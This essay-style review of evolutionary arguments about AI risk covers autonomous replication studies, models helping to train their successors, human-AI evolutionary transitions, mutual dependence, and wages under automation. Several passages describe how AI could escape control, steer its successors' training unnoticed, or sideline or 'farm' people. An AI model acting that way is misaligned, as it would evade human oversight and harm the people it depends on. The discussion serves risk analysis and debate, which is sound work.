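*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two of the 2025 studies of autonomous replication and found that they gave conflicting evidence. Neither showed an AI replicating for long, without help, against realistic obstacles. This supports Boudry's view that AI is not yet feral, but it is weaker support for his view that AI isn't close, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 and far more capable models have followed. By the third quarter of 2025, UK AISI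 had found that several of the skills needed for autonomous replication were improving, although only in simplified settings.

### When models help to build their successors

AI might also gain influence over its own reproduction without escaping. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work. The share clearly rose, but the exact figure is less certain because the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

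This is still the breeder scenario as long as people decide which models to train, release and retire. The 26 per cent figure measures Claude's share of the work, not its share of those decisions. A model that writes most of the training code but doesn't help choose which version survives has less control over reproduction than one that does little except grade the candidates.

However, a model that helps design its successor affects which variations arise. If it tended to choose training examples that were similar to its own answers, its successors would resemble it in ways that nobody had selected. People could correct this bias only if they noticed it. If models also wrote and graded the tests, they would influence selection as well.

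Human supervision would then protect people only to the extent that supervisors could understand and overrule the models' recommendations. Dog breeders managed without understanding genetics because they could look at the puppies themselves, whereas these supervisors would be relying on AI models to assess their own successors.

### The physical needs of machines

All these scenarios leave AI dependent on an economy that people run. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen ask what would happen over a much longer period if machines could maintain and replace all their own parts. Their argument doesn't depend on the machines' goals.

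Landry and Ellen's argument begins with the different conditions that machines and living bodies need. People need oxygen, liquid water and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas oxygen and moisture corrode metal, and making chips requires heat and chemicals that would kill a person. Machines would also affect their surroundings in countless ways, and those whose effects happened to help them last longer or multiply would become more common. Over time, they argue, this selection would push the environment towards what machines need, which would be lethal to humans.

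Cyanobacteria are a loose precedent, though Müller and colleagues mention them for a different purpose. These microbes were the first to release large amounts of oxygen through photosynthesis, and without having any intentions, they made much of the planet hostile to the organisms that had lived there before.

Cyanobacteria also illustrate the objection about timescale, since they took many millions of years to change the atmosphere. Machines could change their surroundings much faster, as human industry already does, but Landry and Ellen's argument doesn't establish how fast they would. If the process took thousands of years, other events would probably determine humanity's fate first, and people would have a long time to notice the problem and respond.

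A difference in needs does not always lead to extinction. Cows in India have long been protected for religious reasons that have little to do with their usefulness. But that custom is only a few thousand years old, and cows need much the same air, water and warmth as people do. Protecting humans might take machines more effort, because they would have to maintain conditions they had no use for.

A more fundamental objection is that an advanced AI might halt its own evolution. Natural selection needs variation, and computers can copy files exactly. If an AI checked each copy against the original using a 256-bit checksum, a kind of digital fingerprint, the chance of missing a random error would be about 1 in 10⁷⁷. An AI that wanted to keep its goals would have a reason to do this.

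Landry and Ellen argue that selection acts on what machines do in the physical world as well as on their code. Identical programs can behave differently in a worn-out robot and a new one, or after learning from different experiences. An AI would have to detect and correct all the harmful effects of such differences, which they think no system could do. *Deconfusing AI and evolution* considers whether developers could impose reliable constraints in advance. Such constraints would limit the AI's ability to adapt, perhaps so much that it never became fully autonomous. As one commenter replied, knowing that this trade-off exists doesn't tell us where its limits lie.

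The example of smallpox suggests a further weakness, which is that an AI wouldn't have to eliminate every harmful variation. It would only have to stop harmful variants from reproducing as fast as they are removed. Landry and Ellen would have to show that correction can never do this. But an AI that halted its own evolution would also preserve whatever goals it had at the time, so it would keep the planet habitable for people only if it already had a reason to.

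## Could humans and AI become parts of a larger individual?

A population of independent AI systems could become humanity's rival, but some biologists think that people and AI could become parts of a new organism. Organisms that had lived and reproduced separately have done this several times in the history of life.

The closest parallel is the complex cell, which has a nucleus and other internal compartments and makes up animals, plants and fungi. In the standard account, an archaeon, a microbe that looks much like a bacterium, formed a partnership with a bacterium that ended up inside it. The bacterium's descendants are the mitochondria, which have lost most of their genes and can't reproduce outside the cell. According to Nautilus' *The unique merger that made you and ewe and yew*, complex cells arose only once in more than three billion years, which suggests that such mergers rarely succeed.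 The merger may also have involved more partners. A study reported by IRB Barcelona, a research institute, found contributions from several other bacteria and a process lasting millions of years.

Multicellular bodies, by contrast, arose dozens of times. Their cells are close relatives that stay together after dividing, and in most animals only eggs and sperm carry genes to the next generation. Honeybee colonies are similar, since the workers rarely breed and the queen produces both the workers and the next queens. Biologists call a transition "fraternal" when relatives join, as in bodies and hives, and "egalitarian" when unrelated partners join, as in the complex cell. A union of humans and AI would be egalitarian, though the term does not imply that the partners end up equal.

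Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, explains that for such wholes to be individuals, they must themselves meet Lewontin's conditions. Beehives do, because they differ, they found new hives, and a new hive resembles the old one since its bees descend from the same queen. The parts must also come to depend on the whole to reproduce. A skin cell can divide, but its descendants die with the body, so its genes can reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm. The parts can still conflict with the whole, because a cell that escapes the body's controls can multiply into a tumour.

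### Selection at two levels

Suppose there are two groups of 100. Group A has 80 cooperators and 20 defectors, and group B has 20 cooperators and 80 defectors. Everyone's fitness is 1 plus the group's share of cooperators, and defectors get 0.1 more because they enjoy the benefits of cooperation without paying for it. After one round of reproduction, the numbers are:

| | Fitness of cooperators | Fitness of defectors | Cooperators | Defectors | Share of cooperators |
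|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1.8 | 1.9 | 144 | 38 | 80% → 79.1% |
| Group B | 1.2 | 1.3 | 24 | 104 | 20% → 18.8% |
| Both together | | | 168 | 142 | 50% → 54.2% |

The cooperators' share falls within both groups but rises overall because the more cooperative group grows faster. The Price equation separates the two effects, with selection between the groups adding 5.2 percentage points to the cooperators' share and selection within them subtracting 1.0.

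The gain lasts only while the groups stay different. If everyone mixed and then formed two new groups with the same share of cooperators in each, that share would fall to 52.6 per cent in the next round. If the original groups kept growing without mixing or splitting, defectors would outnumber cooperators even in group A after about 24 rounds. Cooperation can last if successful groups keep founding new groups like themselves before defectors take over.

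For humans and AI, the groups might be families that each have their own AI, companies with human staff and AI agents, or whole societies. A cooperator might be an employee who shares what she knows, or an AI agent that leaves computing power for others. Many such groups would have to exist, and the successful ones would have to produce new groups like themselves.

Rainey describes an experiment in which researchers imposed these conditions on bacteria. They used two strains that were identical except that one glowed green and the other red, and started 60 communities in small wells, each with an equal mixture that looked yellow. Every 48 hours they discarded half the communities and started two new ones from each of the rest, using about 100 cells for each. When they chose the survivors at random, the green strain, which grew slightly faster, had taken over every community after 35 rounds.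 When they kept the yellowest communities, the mixture survived.

The bacteria had no tendency to cooperate. The researchers supplied the separate wells, the reproduction and the standard of success, which Rainey calls scaffolding. Inheritance was poor at first, because a sample of 100 cells from an even mixture is typically off by four or five percentage points. Rainey expects continued selection to favour cells that keep the mixture even, for example by sticking to the other strain. In computer models, interactions that correct the mixture evolve, and the communities then keep resembling their parents after the modellers remove the scaffolding.

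### Rainey's three versions

In his 2023 paper, Rainey proposes a scaffold for people and AI. Suppose a law required everyone to have an AI device that learned from its owner, and required parents to copy the contents of their devices to their children's. Children would then inherit their parents' AI as well as their genes. If some combinations of person and AI led to more children than others, natural selection would act on the combinations. The AI would not have to reproduce by itself or become part of human DNA.

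Some of this already happens. Phones influence what people believe, how they choose partners and look after their health, and parents often hand down phones with their apps and data still on them. But no rule makes this inheritance reliable. People can also still live without their devices, though Rainey expects selection to make them more dependent. He answers the objection that people have always evolved alongside tools such as hammers by saying that a hammer can't learn from its owner and respond. He worries that governments or religious groups might tamper with what families pass on.

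Rainey calls such transitions "imminently realizable". A government could introduce the law quickly, but selection among families would be slow. A variant with a 10 per cent advantage takes 48 rounds of selection to grow from 1 per cent of the population to half, which for families would be about 1,200 years. Lo and Zhao estimate that at least 25 generations of AI pass in each human generation. If each new model kept 90 per cent of what a family's AI had learned, only about 7 per cent of what a child inherited would be left by the time she had children. A company that gave every family the same new model could also erase the differences between families that selection depends on.

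In 2025 Rainey and Michael Hochberg, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier, published a different version in PNAS. Bownds (2025) reproduces their opening paragraphs in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* Rainey and Hochberg imagine an AI embedded in societies all over the world, "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". Economic and other competition would favour AI that was good at lasting and at coordinating people. It would learn from people and influence them, and would probably rewrite its own code in response. People would supply energy and reproduce, while the AI handled information.

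The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists Rainey and Hochberg's present-day signs that humans and AI could become parts of a larger individual. AI already influences people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education. People train AI, which then changes their behavior, and they increasingly rely on it for memory and decisions. These signs show influence and dependence, but not joint inheritance. For example, a dating app may affect which children are born, but those children don't inherit the app's algorithm.

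Rainey and Hochberg call their idea speculative and, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025), find it difficult to predict whether such a transition would be adaptive. They also want societies to steer the transition, but heise online's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?* reports that it is unclear whether existing tools can do so while AI develops this quickly.

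In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey asks how something that begins as a product or tool could become a partner. In an autogenic transition, a lineage produces the new part itself instead of joining with an outsider. Biology has only partial precedents. Some cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish spread from one animal to another, so an independent lineage can arise from an animal's own cells, but these lineages are parasites. In experiments with microbes, mutant cells that exploited simple groups could also help found new groups, which is closer to becoming a useful part.

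Rainey now distinguishes three ways AI might become involved in forming a larger individual. It could be a lasting infrastructure that does not reproduce, which broadly describes today's large language models. It could form its own lineages that enter partnerships with people, and both sides would then need ways to control conflicts of interest. Or children could inherit it, as he proposed in 2023. He considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition. Infrastructure alone would fail his test for a new individual, so the worldwide AI he described with Hochberg could be at most a scaffold for one.

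According to the Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), the paper clarifies how people could recognise a transition but does not predict that one will happen. Rainey thinks a transition would be easy to miss because people are used to thinking of AI as a tool.

### A planetary organism

Other writers think the larger whole already exists and covers the planet. H. G. Wells wrote of a "World Brain" almost a century ago. The later term "global brain" refers to the idea that people and computers, linked by communication networks, process information together much as neurons do. *A World of Views* (2014) describes society as a superorganism of humans and machines. On this view, its behaviour depends much more on how its members interact than on what each is like.

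The technology writer Kelly (2014), in *Technium Unbound*, gives the most detailed version. His superorganism consists of billions of human minds and phones, and the chips and cables that connect them. He looks for lifelike properties in it, such as self-regulation and behaviour that no part shows on its own. He stresses how much technologies depend on each other. For example, when the artist Thomas Thwaites tried to make a toaster from raw materials, the result cost about 2,000 dollars and worked for thirty seconds. Kelly says people also depend on the whole system and would not survive if it failed. In 2014 he compared the superorganism to a planet-sized mushroom, which might have some autonomy without being intelligent.

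Rainey's conditions are hard for a planetary system to meet because there is only one such system. In the two-group example, cooperators gained only because one group outgrew the other. With a single group, only the defectors' advantage remains. Kelly could reply that a system can regulate itself without having evolved by natural selection, as a city's economy does to some extent. But bodies are closely coordinated because, over a long history, badly coordinated ones left fewer offspring, and a planetary system has no such history. It might still control people's lives, since it wouldn't need to reproduce to do so.

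John Smart (2026), who heads the Acceleration Studies Foundation, argues that life has repeatedly added faster and more complex networks to those it already had. His sequence starts with networks of genes and continues with complex cells, multicellular bodies, nervous systems, and human culture and technology. He calls AI "a new, natural, network layer of life" and says that earlier networks persist when new ones appear, though this leaves open how well people would fare. Complex cells and bodies reproduce as wholes, but a nervous system is part of an animal, and a culture can spread without having distinct offspring, so AI could be the next network in the sequence without being part of a new individual.

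Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, regards symbiogenesis, in which existing kinds of organisms merge into a new kind, as a major source of complexity in evolution, and sees the partnership between people and AI as a continuation of it. He also thinks life is a form of computation. In *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, he relies on the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed that a machine could reproduce by following coded instructions, much as a cell uses DNA. In an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2025), *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*, he says that intelligence comes along with life, because anything that copies itself among other living things benefits from predicting what they will do.

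### Self-replicating programs from random code

Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues tested part of this idea in *Computational Life* (2024). They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. The software repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end and ran the result, which could rewrite itself as it ran. It then cut the string in half and returned both halves to the soup. The researchers set no goal or reward, yet in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, stable self-replicating programs took over within 16,000 rounds. No replicators arose in one other programming language they tried.

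The experiment shows that replication can arise from random code without anyone designing a replicator or selecting for one. To support symbiogenesis, it would also have to show that programs became replicators by combining with each other. In July 2026, Knierim, Versari and colleagues, including Agüera y Arcas, reported in *BFF* that combination was not necessary.

They had developed a direct test for self-replication, so they could detect the first replicator even if it died out before spreading. The test places a program next to random bytes, runs the pair, moves the resulting copy next to fresh random bytes, and repeats this until it has made five generations. They then compared the soup with a search that generated random programs without letting them interact.

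| Method | Average number of programs tested before the first replicator |
|---|---|
| Soup of interacting programs | 5 million |
| Random programs, all bytes equally likely | 29 million |
| Random programs, bytes as common as in the soup just before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random programs, about half the bytes being instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with a byte that helps copies line up added to the instructions | 94,000 |

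The soup beat the plainest random search by a factor of about six, but lost to every search with a better mix of bytes. The comparison is not entirely fair, since the researchers chose the best mixes knowing how the language worked, while the soup had no such help. Knierim and colleagues also tested combination directly by stopping programs from building up long strings out of pieces that earlier programs had copied. Replicators still appeared, so the first ones did not have to be built from copied pieces. But they could no longer take over the soup, so interaction was important for spreading them. Knierim and colleagues no longer consider the soup an effective model of how living things exchange and recombine genes.

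Richards's experiment with 32-byte programs, some of which evolved to stop early during checks, offers some support for the milder claim that exchange between different populations helps complexity grow once replication exists. The experiment, reported in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues including Richards, 2026), divided 524,288 programs among 32 areas, each with its own maths problem. A program that solved its problem could interact up to about three times as often as one that failed. Most early replicators needed all 32 bytes for copying. Later ones needed only a few, which left room for code that did the maths.

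Populations that worked on a single hard problem in isolation consistently failed. Harder problems became solvable when the researchers paired programs with partners from anywhere in the population 5 per cent of the time, so that solutions to easy problems could spread and serve as starting points. However, the programs spread by copying themselves over others, whereas the archaeon and the bacterium formed a lasting partnership that reproduced together. The programs also shared one simple language, so any of them could use another's code, but people and AI have no common hereditary code. These experiments are therefore better evidence about how replication begins than about whether people and AI could merge.

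### Companies, states and mutual dependence

Companies are more plausible candidates than families because they could reproduce faster. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt observes that most organisations don't regularly replicate now because training people and transferring a company's structure is expensive. AI agents that had learned how the company worked could make this cheap. The company would copy its agents to a new site, where they would help to hire and train the staff. If a round of copying took a year, a change that would take families 1,200 years could take companies 48 years.

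Restaurant chains already do something similar when they open branches that follow the same manual. For natural selection to act on these branches, they would have to differ in lasting ways and found new branches that inherited those differences. But the head office usually decides what goes in the manual and where to open, so a successful branch doesn't found others that inherit its improvements. Schönfeldt calls his results preliminary, and he argues from theory rather than from observations of companies.

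Even if companies reproduced in this way, their human members would not become parts of them as mitochondria became parts of cells. A company's AI agents would multiply when the company did, but its employees' children would not automatically join it, so it would recruit people from outside. The company could evolve as a whole, and select the kinds of people it hired, without human reproduction depending on it. For a full transition, people's chances of having children would also have to depend on the company.

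States seem more like organisms in some respects. Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, compares the growth of societies over 12,000 years with the evolution of bodies and insect colonies. He measures size, specialisation and inseparability (members can't leave and survive on their own). The largest political units grew from hundreds of people to more than a billion. Hunter-gatherer bands had perhaps two to four occupations, while one current American list has 5,412. Carmel thinks inseparability became nearly complete with the first city-states in Mesopotamia, nearly 6,000 years ago. He proposes that human society is undergoing a transition in individuality, but acknowledges that the label is doubtful because society differs from the biological cases.

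None of Carmel's measures covers whether societies reproduce. Rainey argues that they don't reproduce as beehives do. One society may expand and replace another, but he compares this to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain. In Carmel's own history, people's growing dependence on their society, which he counts as progress towards individuality, also seems to have made it harder for societies to reproduce. A few members of a hunter-gatherer band could leave and found an independent band, whereas specialists from a city-state could rarely manage without the society they had left. Such dependence doesn't always prevent reproduction, since bees can't survive for long without a hive and hives still found new hives.

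Small societies may therefore be better candidates for a larger individual than modern states. Carmel and colleagues describe a proposal by Claes Andersson and Tamás Czárán that a closed group of people and its distinct culture formed a higher-level individual more than 500,000 years ago. AI could make such groups more distinct if each developed its own systems and passed them on, or more alike if they all used the same few models.

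Mutual dependence alone does not make an individual. Fig trees and the wasps that pollinate them can't reproduce without each other, but young wasps fly off to other trees, so a tree and its wasps don't leave offspring as a unit. The evidence that people increasingly need AI, and that AI needs people, fits a similar arrangement. *Cognition spaces* (2026) nevertheless raises the possibility that human-AI pairs could become a new unit of selection over a long time, under pressures that people find increasingly hard to understand.

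Dependence is not enough to create a single mind either. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, notes that a driver may be unable to do without a navigation system, yet the system remains an external aid. As evidence of a single mind, Shi would look for memories that a person and an AI maintain and revise together and can use for many purposes, and says that nobody has yet established that such memories exist. A human–AI pair could also become a unit of selection without having a single mind, since many biological collectives don't have one.

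Rainey says that people and the microbes in their bodies would evolve as units if babies got all their microbes from their mothers at birth and never picked up others. Some insects do inherit bacteria that they can't live without. But people acquire microbes from many sources throughout life, just as they can switch from one company's AI to another's.

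## Would a larger system keep the humans inside it alive and well?

A system that contained people could treat them well or badly, whether or not people and AI formed an individual in Rainey's strict sense. Optimists point to the history of life, in which each new level formed from units of the level below and can't work without them. Complex cells still contain mitochondria, bodies consist of cells, and societies consist of people. A body that killed all its cells would die too, so natural selection doesn't favour such bodies. If AI is the next level and people are its parts, optimists argue, it should keep them for the same reason.

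A contributor to an online discussion of AI risk argues that nature seems to get the most intelligence per watt by linking many small units instead of enlarging one, so a larger system would have no reason to discard its original parts. Another contributor objects that nature also centralises, since brains evolved separately in unrelated groups of animals. The first contributor does worry that humanity might survive while many individual humans did not, just as some cells became part of bodies when bodies evolved and others didn't.

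The scientist James Lovelock reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in his 2019 book *Novacene*, which predicts that benevolent superintelligent machines will become the dominant form of life. He thought they would need a cool planet as much as people do, and would therefore protect the living things that keep it cool. Landry and Ellen, by contrast, expect machines to push the environment away from what people need. Even if Lovelock is right about temperature, his argument gives machines more reason to protect forests and plankton than to protect people, who have mostly been warming the planet.

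The appeal to past levels also depends on AI being made of people the way a body is made of cells. A body has nothing else to be made of, but AI runs on chips. It needs people to make the chips and keep the power on, much as a factory needs staff, and machines could in principle take over those jobs.

### The argument from mutual dependence

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) makes a more careful case based on this need for people. Richards and colleagues deny that more intelligent species naturally wipe out less intelligent ones. For example, the spread of plants in the Late Devonian period changed the atmosphere and probably helped cause a mass extinction. Three-quarters of all species disappeared, including many that were more intelligent than plants. Richards and colleagues see species as depending on each other rather than ranked on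 a ladder, and they think natural selection is very likely to produce mutualism, in which species benefit each other.

When one species does drive another extinct, they say, it does so by competing with it for resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or altering its climate or habitat. They argue that AI currently does none of these. People supply its energy, raw materials and chips, so it isn't competing with them for resources. It can't physically hunt people, and it could kill them with weapons of mass destruction only if it controlled such weapons, and governments can refuse to give it that control. Its effect on the climate depends on how many data centres people build. A superintelligent AI would presumably realise that it needs people as people need oxygen-producing plants, and would try to preserve humanity.

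They concede that this could change if machines took over mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories, data centres and all the logistics that connect them. An AI might then decide that people were unnecessary. But they expect full automation to take a long time and think each major step would give people a chance to intervene. They conclude that extinction by a rogue AI is possible, but too unlikely to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

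The Devonian example shows that intelligence doesn't decide which species survive. But it is an odd source of comfort, because the plants did their damage without intending to, as cyanobacteria had before them.

The claim about mutualism is weaker than it sounds because partnerships between species, though common, often begin with one exploiting the other. *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum* (Hoffmann and Cooper, 2024) reports that in insects and their relatives, newly acquired bacteria that live inside the host's cells tend to be parasites. They become more helpful if parents pass them on to their offspring. *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses* (Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues, 2019) concludes that many partnerships between microbes may have begun with the host exploiting the other microbe, and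 that the benefits became mutual only later.

Even if a larger system and the humans inside it needed each other, one could still exploit the other. *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* (Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova, 2026) models pairs of species that can't live apart, in which each can evolve to give the other more or to take more from it. The symbiont, which lives inside the host, usually evolved to exploit it. This was more likely when symbionts were numerous, when they mutated or reproduced faster than their hosts, and when they could move from one host to another. The host evolved to take more in return, but often ended up no better off than before.

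AI systems in a human society have all of those features. They exist in many copies, change faster than people do and move easily between users. The comparison is imperfect, because people can often choose which AI to use, while a beetle can't choose to get rid of a bacterium. But it is still a reason not to assume that mutual need normally leads to mutual benefit.

### How long would AI need people?

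Richards and colleagues have good reason to say that AI needs people now, but hosts drop partners they no longer need. Some insects rely on bacteria for nutrients missing from their diet, and *Experimental Sodalis infection eliminates ancient insect symbiont* (Krüsemer, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes how such partnerships end. An insect may acquire the genes to make the nutrient itself, or switch to a richer diet, and the bacteria then become more of a burden than a benefit. Automation could likewise make people more of a burden than a benefit to AI.

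Economists disagree about how soon machines could take over the work that economic growth depends on. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. As computing power grows in his model, machines eventually take over every job that growth depends on. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes one of his assumptions to reflect the observation that things people find effortless, such as walking and handling objects, can need far more computation than mathematics does. If essential physical jobs, such as fixing a data centre's cooling pipes, need enough computation, people could keep doing them long after machines take over mathematics, or for ever if computing power stopped growing.

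However, people can lose a job to AI even if they do it better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) considers work done in a series of steps. When the AI does several steps in a row, a person needs to check only the final result, but the AI has to stop if a person does one of the steps in the middle. The paper proves that however much better people are at a step, giving it to the AI is cheapest under certain conditions on the neighbouring steps. Human jobs could therefore disappear in groups, and sooner than comparing people with machines at each step would suggest.

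Dependence also protects only the people AI depends on. If machines did everything except ten million maintenance jobs, AI would have a reason to look after those workers, their families, and whoever fed and trained them. That could still leave out most of the world's eight billion people.

People would have chances to intervene, but it isn't obvious at which step they would decide to stop. An automated mine or a warehouse run by robots is profitable for its owner and harmless enough by itself.

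### What happened to the parts

Mitochondria are the optimists' best example, since they have survived inside other cells for well over a billion years. But according to *The economics of organellar gene loss and endosymbiotic gene transfer*, mitochondria and chloroplasts (the parts of plant cells that carry out photosynthesis) have fewer than 5 per cent of the genes found in their free-living relatives. Human mitochondria contain more than 1,000 kinds of protein but have fewer than 100 genes. Some of the original genes disappeared, and others moved to the nucleus, where the cell now uses them to make proteins for the mitochondria. A mitochondrion outside the cell would lack the genes for most of its proteins.

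Even mitochondria have proved dispensable. Oxymonads are single-celled organisms that live in the guts of animals, and their ancestors had mitochondria. *Genomics of Preaxostyla Flagellates Illuminates the Path Towards the Loss of Mitochondria* finds that all three species examined have lost them completely, and dates the loss to about 100 million years ago. This is the only known case, so mitochondria have been very secure on the whole, but it shows that cells are able to discard them.

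Bodies routinely kill their own cells. As the worm *C. elegans* develops, it produces 1,090 cells, not counting those that make eggs and sperm, and exactly 131 of them die, according to *A genetic screen identifies C. elegans eif-3.H and hrpr-1 as pro-apoptotic genes*. *Programmed cell death in human respiratory syncytial virus infection* estimates that programmed cell death removes about 100 billion cells a day in an adult human, while *I Spy in the Developing Fly a Multitude of Ways to Die* puts all cell deaths at 200 to 300 billion a day. The body benefits because cells that fail to die when they should can cause cancer.

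Insect colonies restrict who may reproduce. About 99.9 per cent of honeybee workers are sterile, and other bees remove 99 per cent of the eggs that workers do lay, according to *Differential Proteomics in Dequeened Honeybee Colonies Reveals Lower Viral Load in Hemolymph*. One explanation is that workers are more closely related to the queen's sons than to each other's. Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, tested this explanation on 50 species of ants, bees and wasps and found that queens produced most of the males in most species. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) explains that workers stop each other from breeding partly because this makes the colony more efficient. A system of people and AI might also run more efficiently if people had fewer children to look after.

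These cases don't predict what would happen to humans. As far as anyone knows, a skin cell has no interests, and it shares its genes with the eggs or sperm that carry them on, so its death is no loss to it. But the cases do show that a larger system can keep a kind of part going while huge numbers of the individual parts die, and that those that live may not be free to leave or reproduce.

The chicken is probably the most successful bird in history by numbers, but most chickens bred for meat live for only a few weeks, in crowded sheds. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* makes a more hopeful comparison, with Bengal cats, which no longer have to spend energy looking for food. It suggests that an AI might "farm" people for the benefits they could bring, and that people might flourish more than they could on their own. Both comparisons are fair. People keep chickens for meat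 and cats for company, and a cat has to be reasonably content to be good company. How well people fared under AI would likewise depend on what it kept them for.

### Partners that disappeared

Living cells provide evidence only of mergers in which the partners stayed together. Suppose 100 partnerships form, and in 90 of them one side discards or destroys the other. A biologist a billion years later would find only the other ten and conclude that partners always stay together.

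Krüsemer and colleagues watched saw-toothed grain beetles lose a helpful bacterium after infection with a harmful one. The beetle has an ancient bacterial symbiont that supplies an ingredient for its hard outer covering. The researchers injected females with a different bacterium, which spread through their bodies and passed to about 94 per cent of their offspring. More than half of the infected females had died by day 50, whereas 80 per cent of the uninfected ones survived all 80 days of the experiment, and the infected females also had fewer young. The new bacterium still invaded the organs where the old symbiont lived, and the old symbiont showed almost no response. In the third generation, all six of the infected insects examined had lost the old symbiont.

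The old partner was useful to the beetle and the new one was harmful, but the old partner's usefulness did not protect it from its competitor. Six is a small sample, and the beetles needed an injection to catch the new bacterium. Such replacements seem to be rare in nature. For example, *Unity Makes Strength* reports only two documented cases in which aphids replaced their main symbiont, *Buchnera*. This rarity is somewhat reassuring, but the count would miss any lineage that died out after a bad replacement.

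### Trading with something better at everything

Economists offer a similar reassurance, the principle of comparative advantage, which explains why a lawyer who types faster than her secretary still gains from employing him. For example, an AI-controlled robot might be able to write 20 reports or pack 10 boxes in an hour, while a person can write one report or pack five boxes.

| | Reports per hour | Boxes per hour | Reports given up for each box packed |
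|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The person is worse than the AI at both packing boxes and writing reports, but she gives up fewer reports for each box she packs. If she packs five boxes, the AI saves half an hour and can write ten more reports. That leaves more to share, so it makes sense to employ her.

Her wage may still be too low to live on. If anyone can run another AI for a dollar an hour, an employer can get the five boxes she packs in an hour packed for 50 cents, and won't pay her more than that. She would earn at most five dollars in a ten-hour day. If food and shelter cost eight dollars a day, she can't live on her wage, even though both sides gain from the trade. If the price of running an AI halves, the most she can earn halves too.

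The result would be very different if nobody could add more AIs. If each report sold for three dollars, an hour of AI time would then be worth 60 dollars, and she could earn up to 30 dollars an hour for packing the same five boxes. Her value to an employer depends on how cheaply he can get more AI. Restrepo finds the same in his model, where wages approach the value of the computing power that could do the work instead.

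Cheap AI would also make many goods cheaper, perhaps including what she needs to live. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, doubts that this would be enough in the long run, because food needs land and energy, and AIs could push up the price of both. When all workers are human, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, since workers would die and employers would have to pay the rest more. With AI workers available, employers could use them instead of raising pay. Barnett guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

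*On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage applied to horses too, yet their numbers have fallen since 1890 by 40 per cent worldwide and by 90 per cent in Europe. *AGI will not make labor worthless* replies that people are unlikely to suffer the same decline because people and AI are far from perfect substitutes, but it accepts that comparative advantage guarantees people only work, not enough to eat.

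*Life after work* (2025), by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, argues that full automation would probably make most people much better off even as wages collapsed, because people also earn money from investments. They published the essay through Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have a stake in the conclusion. It may still be right, but a pension or a share is worth something only while whoever runs the economy honours it, and comparative advantage gives no reason to expect that they will.

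### Symbiosis or cancer?

In October 2025 Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, discussed this problem with an AI safety researcher who goes by the name plex. Tang suggested that full symbiogenesis might be more stable than a looser partnership, in which one side may end up taking over. In symbiogenesis, the larger agent would absorb the smaller one and represent it, as a cell does its mitochondria. In plex's view, larger agents that cut human input out of their decisions would outcompete those that kept it, because the humans would be unnecessary. People might not die, but they would matter only as much as the larger agents found convenient.

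They tested the idea on Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent Minds run spaceships and look after the humans aboard. According to plex, this works only because the Minds share values and would unite against one that did something repulsive. If they competed for power, the Minds that used the fewest resources on humans would gradually win. Even if every ship had to carry 100,000 conscious humans, the Minds would end up using as few resources as possible to do so. Tang compared this to someone who has to keep a garden to count as a good citizen and fills it with plastic.

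How fast this happened would depend on how much looking after people slowed a group's growth. Suppose one group of AIs grows by 5 per cent a year, and a group that cares for people grows by 4 per cent. If they start out equal, the first will be 2.6 times as large after a century and about 120 times as large after five centuries. If caring for people reduced annual growth by only a tenth of a percentage point, the first group would be just 10 per cent larger after a century. The people would be in danger if the larger group took what the smaller one had, but not simply because their group was smaller.

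Tang and plex agreed that something would have to stop AIs that neglected people, but not on whether this was feasible. Tang wants AI systems that each serve one community and have no ambitions beyond it, and thinks international rules could make other kinds unattractive to investors. Tang's precedent was the treaty that phased out Freon, a refrigerant that damaged the ozone layer, before industry had replacements ready at scale. plex answered that the world has never held back a technology of comparable economic and strategic importance, and that hiding a breach is easier than detecting one. AI also differs from Freon because refrigerator buyers didn't care which gas was used, while some buyers of AI will want the unrestricted ambition that Tang's rules would forbid.

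Another writer online uses the optimists' biology to argue against them, comparing superintelligence to cancer. In this parable, bacteria debate whether to create a "super-cell" that would grow without limit and eat the rest. In the real history of life, ordinary cells achieved far more by joining together, and the bodies they formed evolved ways to suppress cells that grew out of control. The writer concludes that people should get better at cooperating instead of building a superintelligence.

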